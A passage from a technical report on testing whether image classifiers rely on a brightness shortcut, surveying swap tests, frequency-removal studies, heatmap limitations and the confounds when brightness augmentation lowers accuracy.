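Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Feature salience*. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, darkened half of the animal pictures, lightened half of the vehicle pictures, and gave the rest the same middling distribution of lightness. Networks trained on this collection had an AUROC of 96.8 percent on test pictures with the same link between lightness and class. On test pictures that all had the middling distribution, their AUROC was 87.0 percent, only about three points lower than that of networks trained without the cue. It fell to 64.3 percent when Clark and colleagues darkened a quarter of the test pictures in each class and lightened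 another quarter.

These numbers are very close to what a network would score if it followed lightness wherever it could and used the content only to separate pictures with the same lightness. Suppose that content alone ranks such pairs correctly 87 percent of the time. On test pictures with the original link, lightness correctly ranks three quarters of all animal–vehicle pairs, and content has to decide the rest:

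0.75 + 0.25 × 0.87 = 96.8 percent.

On the balanced pictures, lightness differs in five eighths of the pairs and is right about half of those:

0.5 × 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.87 = 63.9 percent.

This calculation, made for this report, suggests that the planted cue almost completely overrode the image content. If the test had only evened out the lightness, the same networks would have seemed to work nearly as intended.

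Which class the answers change to matters as much as how many change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on pictures in which a planted signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, was associated with one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the signal's class. They treated a share above 85 percent as reliance and a share below 10 percent as no reliance.

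Those limits suit a signal that is either present or absent, but brightness varies by degrees. In the worked example, the brightness-only rule changes its prediction for only 55 percent of the dark-class pictures it had classified as dark. The others are so dark that they remain below the threshold after their brightness increases by 0.10.

With 60 test pictures, the neuron in the example would change about seven answers. If all seven changed to the class whose brightness the picture was given, that would be fairly strong evidence that the neuron uses brightness, because seven coin tosses all land the same way only 1.6 percent of the time.

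### Controls of the same size

Any edit might change a network's predictions, so a swap test needs a control that changes the pixels by the same amount without changing their mean. Adding b to each of N pixels makes a change of length |b|√N. A sine-wave pattern has the same length if its amplitude is √2 times the shift, or 0.141 for a shift of 0.10, and it leaves the mean unchanged if a whole number of waves fits across the image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 also works once its mean is subtracted.

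In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added waves like these to test images, one frequency at a time and always at the same strength, and plotted the error rate for each frequency. A wave of zero frequency is a uniform change in brightness. A CIFAR-10 network trained in the usual way was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest.

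Fine-grained controls can therefore cause more errors than the swap, even in a network with a brightness shortcut. A developer who compared only the number of errors might wrongly conclude that brightness hardly matters. The controls should include slow waves, such as a single cycle across the picture, and the comparison should consider which class the errors favour. A network with a brightness shortcut tends to assign swapped pictures to the class whose brightness they received, whereas errors on the controls should show no such pattern. If a slow wave consistently shifts predictions towards one class, the network may be using uneven lighting, such as that from a lamp that always stood on the left.

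How much an edit lowers accuracy also depends on how the network was trained. When Yin and colleagues trained networks on pictures with added noise, the networks became much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones.

When pixels saturate at the brightest or darkest value, the mean brightness moves by less than intended, which can make both the swap and its controls unreliable. Developers should measure the mean again after the edit and report how many pixels reached the limit.

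### What affinity measures

Researchers who study augmentation have a name for the overall change in accuracy in tests like these. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, define the affinity of an augmentation as

affinity = A(m, D′) − A(m, D).

Here m is a model trained without the augmentation, D is a set of ordinary validation pictures, D′ is the same set with the augmentation applied once to each picture, and A is accuracy. An affinity of zero means the alteration does not change accuracy, and a negative value means the altered pictures are unlike those the model learned to classify.

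Affinity is easy to compute, and it reflects only changes that affect the model. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues illustrate this with two bell-shaped classes separated by a straight boundary. Moving the data across the boundary changes affinity, but moving it along the boundary leaves affinity at zero, even though a statistical measure of the distance between the old and new data would rise. Similarly, a network that ignored brightness would have an affinity of zero for any brightness change that didn't destroy detail.

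A negative affinity is harder to interpret. Randomly lightening or darkening each picture by 0.10 gives the brightness-only rule an affinity of −7.0 points. Hu and colleagues' ResNet50 lost 6.8 points when they multiplied brightness by 1.6, though nothing suggests that it relied on a brightness shortcut. Per-class results from a sweep can distinguish the two cases, but affinity averages over the classes.

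Affinity is also a weak guide to whether training with an augmentation would help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured it for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, and found that it predicted accuracy poorly among the useful ones. Rotating half of the CIFAR-10 pictures by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points, yet networks trained with it gained more than 2 points on ordinary test pictures. They predicted accuracy better when they added a second measure, diversity, which is the error left on the training pictures after training with the augmentation. Measuring diversity requires a new training run.

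### Removing one frequency component at a time

A network that ignores average brightness could still use gradual shading across the image. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes several earlier tests for this dependence, which filter out parts of the frequency spectrum. The most relevant recent work, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026), studies images in which texture matters more than an object's outline.

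The edits used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns arranged in a grid. The top left corner contains the average of each colour channel, and the patterns become finer towards the bottom right. Each diagonal of the grid counts as one component, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 447. The first component contains only the averages, and the second contains the two slowest changes, one from side to side and one from top to bottom.

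Şirin and colleagues measure how much a trained network uses a component by setting that component to zero in the test images. The resulting fall in accuracy is the component's accuracy contribution. This part of the method needs no retraining.

They applied it to ResNet50 networks trained from scratch on images of ground surfaces, fabrics and bowel tissue slides, among others. The lowest few components contributed by far the most, and the very lowest contributed 28 percent for ground surfaces and 24 percent for tissue. Contributions were more evenly spread in CIFAR-10, where object shapes matter more.

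These contributions probably overstate the effect of real changes in lighting. Setting the first component to zero takes a picture with a mean of 0.50 down to a mean of 0, which is five times the shift in the swap test. Removing a fine component changes the picture far less. The same edit didn't produce such a lopsided result on CIFAR-10, which partly answers this objection. A fairer test would replace each component with its average over all the test pictures rather than zero.

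#### Retraining without the low frequencies

Şirin and colleagues also removed low-frequency components from the training and test pictures and trained new networks. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose by up to 10 points. For ground surfaces, nearly all of the gain came from removing the first component, which is the average brightness and colour. Across six training set-ups with the same optimiser, mean accuracy was 69.0 percent with whole pictures, 76.0 percent without the first component, and at most 76.8 percent when they removed more.

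They count a dependence on low frequencies as a shortcut if removing those frequencies improves ordinary accuracy. This is broader than defining a shortcut as a rule that fails when the collection conditions change. Part of the gain could occur because networks train better on images with the same average brightness, as they might after per-image standardisation.

The results under changed conditions are closer to the usual meaning of "shortcut". Artificial fog mainly alters low frequencies, and even the mildest setting reduced accuracy on the texture collections by up to 70 points. Networks trained without the lowest-frequency components did up to 40 points better in fog. Their results with blur were mixed, because they depended more on the fine detail that blur removes.

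Şirin and colleagues also used NICO++, a collection of everyday objects photographed in settings such as grass, water and dim light. They trained networks on some settings and tested them on another. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 8 points.

Removing the low frequencies did not help two vision transformers classify fabrics. For galaxies and satellite pictures, it lowered accuracy by about 1 point on ordinary tests but raised it by 3 to 7 points on corrupted pictures. The low frequencies in those collections carried useful information that corruption easily damaged.

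In artificial pictures made by Wang and colleagues, ResNet18 first learned to recognise whichever class had the most distinctive frequencies, even when those were the highest in the picture. Low frequencies therefore aren't always the easiest cue to learn.

#### Resolution and pretrained encoders

Reducing the size of the pictures increased the dependence on average brightness and colour. The contribution of the lowest component changed as follows.

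| Picture size | Ground surfaces | Bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 28% | 24% |
| 112 × 112 | 41% | 33% |
| 56 × 56 | 47% | 35% |

Shrinking an image removes fine detail, so a network has fewer features to use besides average brightness. Developers who shrink their images to save computing time should therefore run the brightness sweep at the size they intend to use.

Şirin and colleagues also tested five pretrained encoders, each with frozen weights and a new linear classifier on top. They tested three general encoders, DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP, on ground surfaces. On the bowel slides, they tested Hibou-L and CONCH, which are specialised for histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope.

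| Encoder | Contributions of the lowest components | Accuracy after removing low frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 6% and 5% | Rose by up to 1.5 points, and by up to 4 on corrupted pictures |
| DINOv3 | 3% and 2.6% | Steady at first, then fell |
| CLIP | 14%, 8%, 15% and 11% | Fell sharply |
| Hibou-L | 6% to 9% | Steady at first, then fell |
| CONCH | Not given | Fell sharply |

The two caption-trained encoders, CLIP and CONCH, depended most on low frequencies. This fits the finding of Ramos and colleagues that such encoders carry the strongest traces of image processing. However, the fall in accuracy doesn't show that CLIP was using a shortcut, because a frozen encoder can't adapt to pictures without low frequencies, and those frequencies may contain real information about the surface. The comparison between CLIP and DINOv2 is also uneven, because only DINOv2's classifier trained on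 randomly cropped and flipped pictures.

Specialised pretraining didn't guarantee better results. CONCH classified 82 percent of the tissue images correctly, compared with 84 percent for a ResNet50 trained from scratch. Removing low frequencies raised the ResNet50 to 88 percent, close to the 90 percent of Hibou-L, which is more than ten times larger.

Şirin and colleagues used collections of 10,000 to 350,000 images. The earlier calculations suggest that networks trained on a few hundred images would rely even more on average brightness, but they did not test this. Researchers can still measure contributions to accuracy with a small collection, but each estimate will be much less certain.

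### Why heatmaps suit a whole-image cue poorly

Many developers look for shortcuts with heatmaps, also called attribution maps, such as the saliency map that exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect pictures. A heatmap can reveal a cue that sits in one place, but average brightness covers the whole picture. Suppose a network's score is simply a multiple w of the mean:

score = w·m = (w/N) Σ xᵢ.

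One common kind of heatmap shows how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel. Here the sensitivity is w/N for every pixel, so the map is blank. Other methods multiply the sensitivity by the pixel's value, which gives w·xᵢ/N, so the map is a copy of the picture. The popular method Integrated Gradients gives exactly this result for such a rule when it starts from a black picture. If the picture shows a pale beetle on dark cloth, the beetle will stand out on the heatmap, and a developer could easily conclude that the network had recognised it.

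Clark and colleagues found much the same with real networks. They calculated how much importance five attribution methods gave to a picture's lightness, as opposed to its hue and saturation. For four methods, the importance of lightness rose when the researchers lightened a test picture and fell when they darkened it, with no noticeable difference between networks trained with lightness as a cue, with lightness changed at random, or with no changes. The fifth method, Deconvolution, gave altered lightness more importance only in networks that had learned the cue.

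In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues put a translucent watermark on 80 percent of dog pictures and 20 percent of cat pictures. On test pictures with the watermark, all five methods gave that area roughly twice the average importance, even for networks trained without watermarks. Whether the test picture had the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful cue or random noise in training explained at most 3 percent, and Deconvolution did no better than the other methods here.

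They then stored the same pictures with the pixel values reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. This didn't change what the pictures showed, and the networks classified them just as well, but two of the explanation methods reversed their results and gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

#### Finding a signal that nobody suspects

Zhou and colleagues tested heatmaps on bird photographs with planted artefacts, including a brightness change in part of the picture. They assigned the labels at random, so that only the artefact could predict them, and examined the networks that reached at least 95 percent accuracy. A correct heatmap should have put nearly all the importance inside the altered area. The best method, SHAP, put 69 percent there on average when the area covered 40 percent of the picture. This measure can't assess a change to the whole picture,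 because every heatmap would score 100 percent.

Heatmaps are less useful when the developer doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals in X-rays and dog photographs: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. Heatmaps showed the tag and the stripes if the tester already knew of them and chose pictures that contained them. Heatmaps did not reliably show the blur, which is harder to see and the closest of the three to a brightness cue.

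False alarms were common too. In hand X-rays, one method's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to a perfect map of the tag when the network used the tag, and 0.56 when it did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues also tried two other kinds of explanation. One measures how strongly a network responds to a user-defined concept, and the other lists the training pictures that most influenced an answer. Neither revealed a signal that the user had not thought to test.

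They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend dog classifiers for use. Participants who had not been told about possible false signals did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only those shown explanations from the concept-based method clearly rejected them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may detect unknown signals, and it proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on the same scale. Every signal that Adebayo and colleagues planted covered only part of the picture, so their results don't directly measure how well heatmaps detect average brightness.

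Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any heatmap method before relying on it. For a brightness cue, a developer could shuffle the labels of the training pictures, lighten all those now in one class, and train a network on them. That network can only succeed by using brightness. If its heatmaps look like those of an ordinary network, heatmaps won't reveal a brightness shortcut in the classifier the developer wants to check. The same network should fail the sweep and swap tests, so it can be used to check those tests too.

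### Tests that compare several networks

Two other methods measure how much a classifier depends on a known attribute, which could be brightness or the recording session, but both require training extra networks.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) describe a method called ShorT in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and to predict the patient's age as a second task. They varied the strength and direction of the age task's influence on training, so that some networks carried more information about age and others less. They then checked whether networks with more information about age also had more uneven accuracy across age groups.

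Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks for each version of the data. In the original collection, the correlation between the error in predicting age and the unevenness was −0.22, so networks with less information about age were slightly fairer. When they selected pictures so that patients with fluid were about 11 years older on average, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation disappeared.

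In a study of a skin-condition classifier, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. The network's features contained a lot of information about age, and its accuracy was uneven, but changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on the unevenness. A network can therefore contain information about an attribute without that attribute causing its errors. Similarly, being able to predict the lamp from a network's features doesn't prove that the network uses the lamp to choose a label.

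*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that tries to make heatmaps more reliable by comparing three networks. The first is the network under test, the second has learned the same task from balanced data, and the third has learned to predict the attribute. OSCAR divides the heatmaps into regions, ranks the regions by importance for each network, and combines the rankings over all test images. It then measures how closely the tested network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after removing what the balanced network's ranking explains.

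This correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 in tests where sex was strongly linked to hair colour in photographs of faces, or to disease in chest X-rays and brain scans. It fell as Achara and colleagues added training pictures that broke the link. For faces, it became negative, which they attribute to cues in particular parts of the picture. For chest X-rays, it only moved towards zero, which suggests a cue spread more widely over the picture.

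Using three networks helps with the problem that Clark and colleagues identified. All three produce heatmaps for the same test pictures, so comparing them should remove much of the importance that comes from the pictures themselves. But OSCAR assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every picture, which is true of brain scans and rarely of beetle photographs. It also needs a balanced training set, and a collection of a few hundred pictures with a large brightness gap may have too few light pictures of the dark class to build one.

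*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the method, which sorts the individual heatmaps into groups instead of combining them all. This can reveal a cue that affects only some pictures, such as a reflection that appeared on one afternoon. This version still requires the three networks and an attribute chosen in advance.

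## When training with brightness augmentation lowers accuracy

In another common check, a developer trains one network on ordinary pictures and another with brightness augmentation, then compares their accuracy on the same ordinary test pictures. If the augmented network does worse, the first one may have relied on a brightness shortcut, but several other causes can produce an equally large drop in accuracy.

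### A calculation with two cues

This example adds a shape cue to the first worked example, in which mean brightness averages 0.45 and 0.55 in the two classes, with a spread of 0.10. The shape cue is independent of brightness but has the same difference between classes and the same spread. Each cue therefore has a class gap of 1 and gives 69.1 percent accuracy on its own. All figures in this example are this reference's own illustration, calculated from the Gaussian model.

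The network follows Fisher's rule and weights each cue by its mean difference divided by its variance (the squared spread). Both weights come to 0.10 / 0.10² = 10. Only their ratio matters, so we can call them both 1 and measure each cue in units of its spread:

score = shape + brightness.

The class averages of this score are 1 + 1 = 2 apart, and its spread is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The gap is therefore 2 / 1.41 = 1.41, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1.41 / 2) = 76.0 percent.

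Now suppose brightness augmentation adds a random shift to each training picture, with an average of zero and a spread of 0.20. Independent variances add, so the variance of brightness within a class rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The difference between the classes is still 0.10. The weight on brightness therefore falls to a fifth of its old value:

score = shape + 0.2 × brightness.

The test pictures have no added brightness shifts, so their brightness still has its original spread. The class averages of the new score are 1.2 apart and its spread is √(1² + 0.2²) = 1.02, so the averages are 1.2 / 1.02 = 1.18 spreads apart. Accuracy is 72.2 percent, a loss of 3.8 points.

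At a new site with the same lighting for both classes, brightness no longer separates the classes but still adds to the spread of the score. The gap is 1 / 1.41 = 0.71 for the ordinary network and 1 / 1.02 = 0.98 for the augmented one. If the lighting difference is reversed, brightness shifts the score toward the wrong class, and the gap is (1 − 1) / 1.41 = 0 for the ordinary network and (1 − 0.2) / 1.02 = 0.78 for the augmented one.

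| Training | Random split | Both classes lit alike | Lighting reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| With brightness augmentation | 72.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |

Augmentation lowers accuracy by 3.8 points where the lighting difference between the classes persists and raises it by 5.0 points where the difference disappears. For a developer who expects only these two situations, the augmented network is the better choice if at least 44 percent of future pictures will come from sites that light both classes alike.

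### The same loss when brightness is real evidence

Suppose instead that the light class is a beetle with paler wing cases, and that every site uses the same calibrated lamp. Random-split accuracy is still 76.0 percent without augmentation and 72.2 percent with it, because the calculation doesn't depend on why the classes differ in brightness. The difference now exists at every site, so the augmented network is 3.8 points less accurate at all of them.

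A drop in accuracy after training with brightness augmentation doesn't by itself show that the classifier relied on a shortcut, because brightness may be a real feature of the classes. Both situations produce the same pictures, so more training runs or more pictures from the same set-up won't distinguish them. That requires either information about how the developers collected the pictures or a test under a held-out condition.

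An experiment with colour shows how much the effect of an augmentation depends on the task. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) trained encoders without labels on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using different colour changes. They then trained linear classifiers on the encoders' features to recognise either the CIFAR-100 classes or 102 kinds of flower.

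| Colour changes in training | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.8% | 42.0% |
| Brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and greyscale | 59.9% | 30.0% |

The full set of augmentations raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 but lowered it on flowers, where colour helps identify the class. Changing only brightness and contrast lowered accuracy by ten points on CIFAR-100 but raised it on flowers. One could not have predicted the gain on flowers from the loss on CIFAR-100.

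Image size also mattered. When Zini and colleagues trained on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, the full set of changes gave 93.2 percent accuracy on flowers, while their own augmentation, which imitates natural changes in the colour of light, gave 90.3 percent. They suggest that shape and texture are so informative at this size that colour adds little.

### Rival causes and their controls

Some drops in accuracy are unrelated to the information in the average brightness. For each cause in the table, developers can run a control on their own image collection.

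| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lost brightness information, legitimate or not | Add each picture's original mean brightness to the network's score | The loss disappears |
| Clipped pixels | Apply the same shifts without cutting off values | The loss shrinks |
| Too little training, or unsuitable settings | Train both networks longer and tune each separately | The loss shrinks |
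| General disturbance of the picture | Use an equally large augmentation that preserves the mean | The loss is about the same |
| Noise | Use several training runs and more test pictures | The loss changes size or direction |

#### Giving the brightness back

A logistic regression with two inputs, the augmented network's score and the picture's original mean brightness, can test whether the network lost useful brightness information. In the example, adding 0.8 × brightness to the augmented score turns it back into shape + brightness and restores accuracy to 76.0 percent. The developer should also run the regression with the ordinary network's score. That network should gain nothing, because it already gives brightness the best weight. If both networks gain equally, the ordinary one wasn't using brightness either, and the loss has another cause. The regression needs pictures that neither network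 trained on.

Zini and colleagues did something similar with colour by joining the features of two encoders. On a collection of textures, an encoder trained with the usual colour changes reached 71.4 percent. Joining it to a second encoder of the same kind gave 73.5 percent, but joining it to one trained with their gentler augmentation gave 80.5 percent. Most of the gain came from the different colour training, not from the second encoder itself.

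This control works equally well for a lamp and for pale wing cases, so it doesn't show whether the recovered information is legitimate.

#### Clipped pixels

Cutting off pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 can destroy shape as well as brightness. If the pixels in the example have a contrast of 0.20 and follow a bell curve, about 3 percent of them would fall outside the range without augmentation, and about 10 percent would with random brightness shifts of spread 0.20. A pale beetle on a white card could lose its outline.

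Some published recipes use much larger shifts. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) shift brightness by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, in either direction at full strength, and clip the result. They apply these changes to 80 percent of the training pictures, so a uniform mid-grey picture would come out completely black or completely white about 30 percent of the time.

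To check for clipping, developers can store the pixels as decimal numbers and leave the brightness-shifted values unclipped, since the network can process values above 1, such as 1.2. If most of the accuracy loss disappears, clipping caused that part of the loss.

#### Graded strengths

Repeating the comparison with weaker and stronger shifts tests whether the accuracy loss varies with shift strength as the two-cue calculation predicts. In that calculation, the weight on brightness is 1 / (1 + (σ / 0.10)²) for random shifts of spread σ.

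| Spread of the shifts | Weight on brightness | Random split | Both classes lit alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 76.0% | 63.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 75.9% | 65.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 74.9% | 67.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 72.2% | 68.8% |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| No limit | 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy from losing brightness information levels off at 6.9 points, where the network uses only shape. The drop from clipping keeps growing, because stronger shifts destroy more of the image. A small drop under weak augmentation is ambiguous, since the augmentation may be too weak to remove the brightness cue.

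The best strength of brightness augmentation also varies between datasets. In *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025), random brightness changes made networks slightly worse at estimating the colour of the light in a photograph, while changes chosen to be difficult for the network improved the estimates. For one network, the best step size for choosing these changes was 0.05 on one dataset and 0.15 on another.

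#### An augmentation that preserves the mean

Another control disturbs the pixels without changing their average. The simplest version alters contrast around the picture's own mean m:

x′ = m + c·(x − m).

Multiplying the contrast by c leaves the mean at m. In the two-cue example this preserves the brightness cue, so accuracy should stay at 76.0 percent unless the change damages the shape cue. If accuracy falls as much as it did with brightness augmentation, altering the pictures is probably harmful in itself.

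However, contrast changes can't always match the size of the brightness shifts. A shift of 0.20 changes every pixel by 0.20. In a picture with a contrast of 0.20, an equally large contrast change would have to double the contrast or remove it. The sine waves described earlier are a better match because they can have any strength. Developers should randomly vary the waves' direction and position for each training picture and try several frequencies, since a wave about as wide as the beetle's markings could hide the markings.

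#### Too little training

Augmentation makes the training pictures more varied, so the network may need more training to fit them. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet50 on labelled ImageNet pictures, both with random cropping alone and with cropping plus colour changes that included brightness.

| Epochs | Cropping only | Cropping and colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 76.5% | 75.6% |
| 500 | 76.2% | 76.5% |
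| 1,000 | 75.8% | 75.2% |

The augmented network was 0.9 points less accurate at 90 epochs, but this gap had disappeared by 500, so it is weak evidence about whether the network trained without augmentation depended on colour. By 1,000 epochs both networks had become less accurate and the augmented one was behind again. Developers should therefore compare the networks at several points during training and choose the stopping point for each using validation images that are separate from the final test set.

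Accuracy that is still rising is a better sign of too little training than low accuracy on the augmented training pictures. Even the finished network in the two-cue example is right on only 70.8 percent of the augmented pictures, compared with 72.2 percent of ordinary ones, because the random shifts make brightness less reliable.

The networks trained with and without augmentation also each need suitable training settings. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, trained DINOv2 on ImageNet without colour augmentation. Accuracy was 49.6 percent with settings intended for larger collections and longer training, and 78.7 percent with settings intended for a short run on ImageNet. Changing only the learning rate brought accuracy to 74.2 percent. If a developer tunes the learning rate for one network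 and reuses it for the other, the choice of settings could affect accuracy more than augmentation does.

*Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) reports a much larger drop in accuracy on a small collection of chest X-rays. As the researchers added up to 2,400 augmented images, training accuracy rose slightly but test accuracy fell by about 25 percent on average. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, but the same pattern could appear if the augmented images were too unlike the test images.

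*WeMix* (Xu, Noy and colleagues, 2020) calls such a mismatch data bias and corrects it by training on augmented pictures first and ordinary ones afterwards. This method is useful for training but poor for diagnosing why accuracy fell. In the two-cue example, enough training on ordinary pictures would return both weights to 1. Accuracy would recover to 76.0 percent on the random split but fall back to 63.8 percent where both classes are lit alike, so the recovery could mean that the classifier was using the brightness shortcut again.

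#### Noise between training runs

Networks start from random weights and receive the training images in random order, so results vary between runs. A number called the seed sets these random choices. On ImageNet the variation is small. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a study by Picard in which ResNet50's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across 50 seeds. The variation can be much larger with very small training sets. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), ResNet50's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3 points, both across 8 runs and across 80.

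If accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 = 4.2 points, so a loss of 3.8 points would not be unusual. By this report's calculation, a developer would need about 11 runs with brightness augmentation and 11 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level.

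Three or four runs are often too few to tell whether augmentation lowered accuracy. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared versions of a classifier whose average accuracies over three seeds differed by at most 0.13 points, yet the 95 percent interval for one of these differences ran from −1.8 to +1.7 points. With four pairs of runs, even a loss in every pair isn't significant on a sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, because all four would agree by chance one time in eight. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes this about its own four runs. Six pairs that all agree would be enough, since that happens by chance only 3.1 percent of the time.

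#### Noise from the test pictures

More runs don't make up for a small test set. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives the variance in one run's accuracy due to the limited number of test images as p(1 − p) / m, where p is the accuracy and m is the number of test images. For 76 percent accuracy on 200 images, the standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points.

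Testing both networks on the same pictures cancels some of this variation, because many pictures are easy or hard for both. In the two-cue example, the ordinary network alone is right on 9.6 percent of pictures, and the augmented network alone is right on 5.8 percent. With 200 test pictures, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, so the loss of 3.8 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting it with 80 percent probability would take about 800 test pictures.

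Chen and colleagues describe a permutation test for comparing the two networks, which randomly swaps their answers on individual pictures 100,000 times. They warn that the test accounts only for the choice of test pictures, not for variation between training runs, so developers need to check both.

### How augmentation changes what a network learns

The two-cue calculation assumes that the network gives each cue the best weight for its training pictures. In real networks, the weight given to each cue also depends on the order in which the network learns the cues. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue that augmentation works partly by making some features easier to learn and others harder.

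One example is a collection of pictures in which most cows face right. A network may learn to recognise cows facing right and memorise the few that face left. Flipping the pictures at random makes both directions equally common, so the network is more likely to learn both.

They prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network. In their model, each picture contains one of several useful features and a patch of random noise unique to that picture. The time needed to learn a feature is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of training pictures that contain it. The time needed to memorise a picture from its noise is proportional to n / σ^q, where n is the number of pictures, σ is the strength of the noise and q is a constant of at least 3 that describes the network. The network learns a feature before memorising its pictures only if

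nρ is much larger than σ^q.

The left side is the number of pictures that contain the feature. Augmentation that turns each feature into every other raises this number from nρ to n, so the network can learn even the rare features in time. Without augmentation, the network fits all the training pictures but is wrong on nearly half of the new pictures that contain a rare feature. The proof requires far more dimensions than training pictures and an augmentation that balances the features perfectly, which brightness augmentation doesn't do.

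Shen and colleagues also tested a shortcut directly, using photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They added a row of random pixel values to some of the pictures, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. In one version, they moved only this row up or down by up to two pixels in each epoch. They tested the networks on pictures without the row and averaged the results of five runs.

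Moving the row improved accuracy even when its possible positions for cats and dogs didn't overlap. The row still indicated the class perfectly, so the augmentation removed no information about the label and only made the cue harder to learn. Random cropping often helped more, probably because it also moved the useful features. The experiment is strong evidence that augmentation can weaken a shortcut without eliminating it, but it didn't measure accuracy on a random split that contained the row, where a loss could have appeared.

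Brightness augmentation may work differently, by limiting how much a classifier finally relies on brightness without delaying when it starts to learn it. In the single neuron described earlier, the first training steps depend only on the difference between the class averages, which random shifts with an average of zero don't change. The neuron therefore starts to learn brightness just as fast, but its weight on brightness levels off sooner and at a lower value.

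### Losses concentrated in a few classes

Average accuracy can hide large changes in individual classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet50 on ImageNet with slight random changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of half of the pictures. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 points. Most classes improved, but a significant number got worse, often because the network confused them with classes that differ from them in colour or texture. More frequent or stronger changes lowered the average.

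The main experiments used random cropping, with ten networks at each strength. Strong cropping, which could keep as little as 8 percent of a picture, gave 76.8 percent accuracy overall, compared with 74.7 percent for milder cropping. But on the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most, it gave 53.9 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for milder cropping.

One explanation for the lower accuracy is that augmentation can make images from different classes look alike. A tight crop of a car may contain only a wheel but still be labeled "car", so the network learns to classify wheels as cars. Brightness augmentation can create a similar overlap if it lightens a dark beetle until it resembles a pale species.

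Some of the apparent drop in accuracy came from problems with the labels. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and many pictures show more than one object. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted any plausible label as correct, the drop in accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from about 5 percentage points to 1. Checking the newly misclassified pictures can therefore help developers tell whether the augmentation caused real errors.

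One recommended check is to train a second network with milder augmentation and compare the two networks' mistakes in each class, counting both pictures wrongly assigned to the class and pictures of the class that were missed. In the two-cue example, both classes lose exactly 3.8 points. A loss in only one class would point to something the calculation leaves out, such as clipping that affects mainly pale objects.

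Weakening the augmentation for selected classes can help. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for the classes with the largest increase in images wrongly assigned to them, such as "car" in the example above. Accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes rose from 53.9 to 56.3 percent, while average accuracy across all classes fell by 0.1 percentage points.

Augmenting the brightness of only one class, however, can create a new shortcut. Suppose two classes have the same average brightness and a spread of 0.10, and a developer adds shifts of spread 0.20 to one of them. Very light and very dark training pictures would then nearly always belong to the augmented class. By this reference's calculation, a rule with two thresholds could label 68.5 percent of the training pictures correctly from brightness alone, almost as many as the 69.1 percent from the original shortcut. Developers should apply the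 same brightness augmentation to every class.

### When removing a colour shortcut raises accuracy

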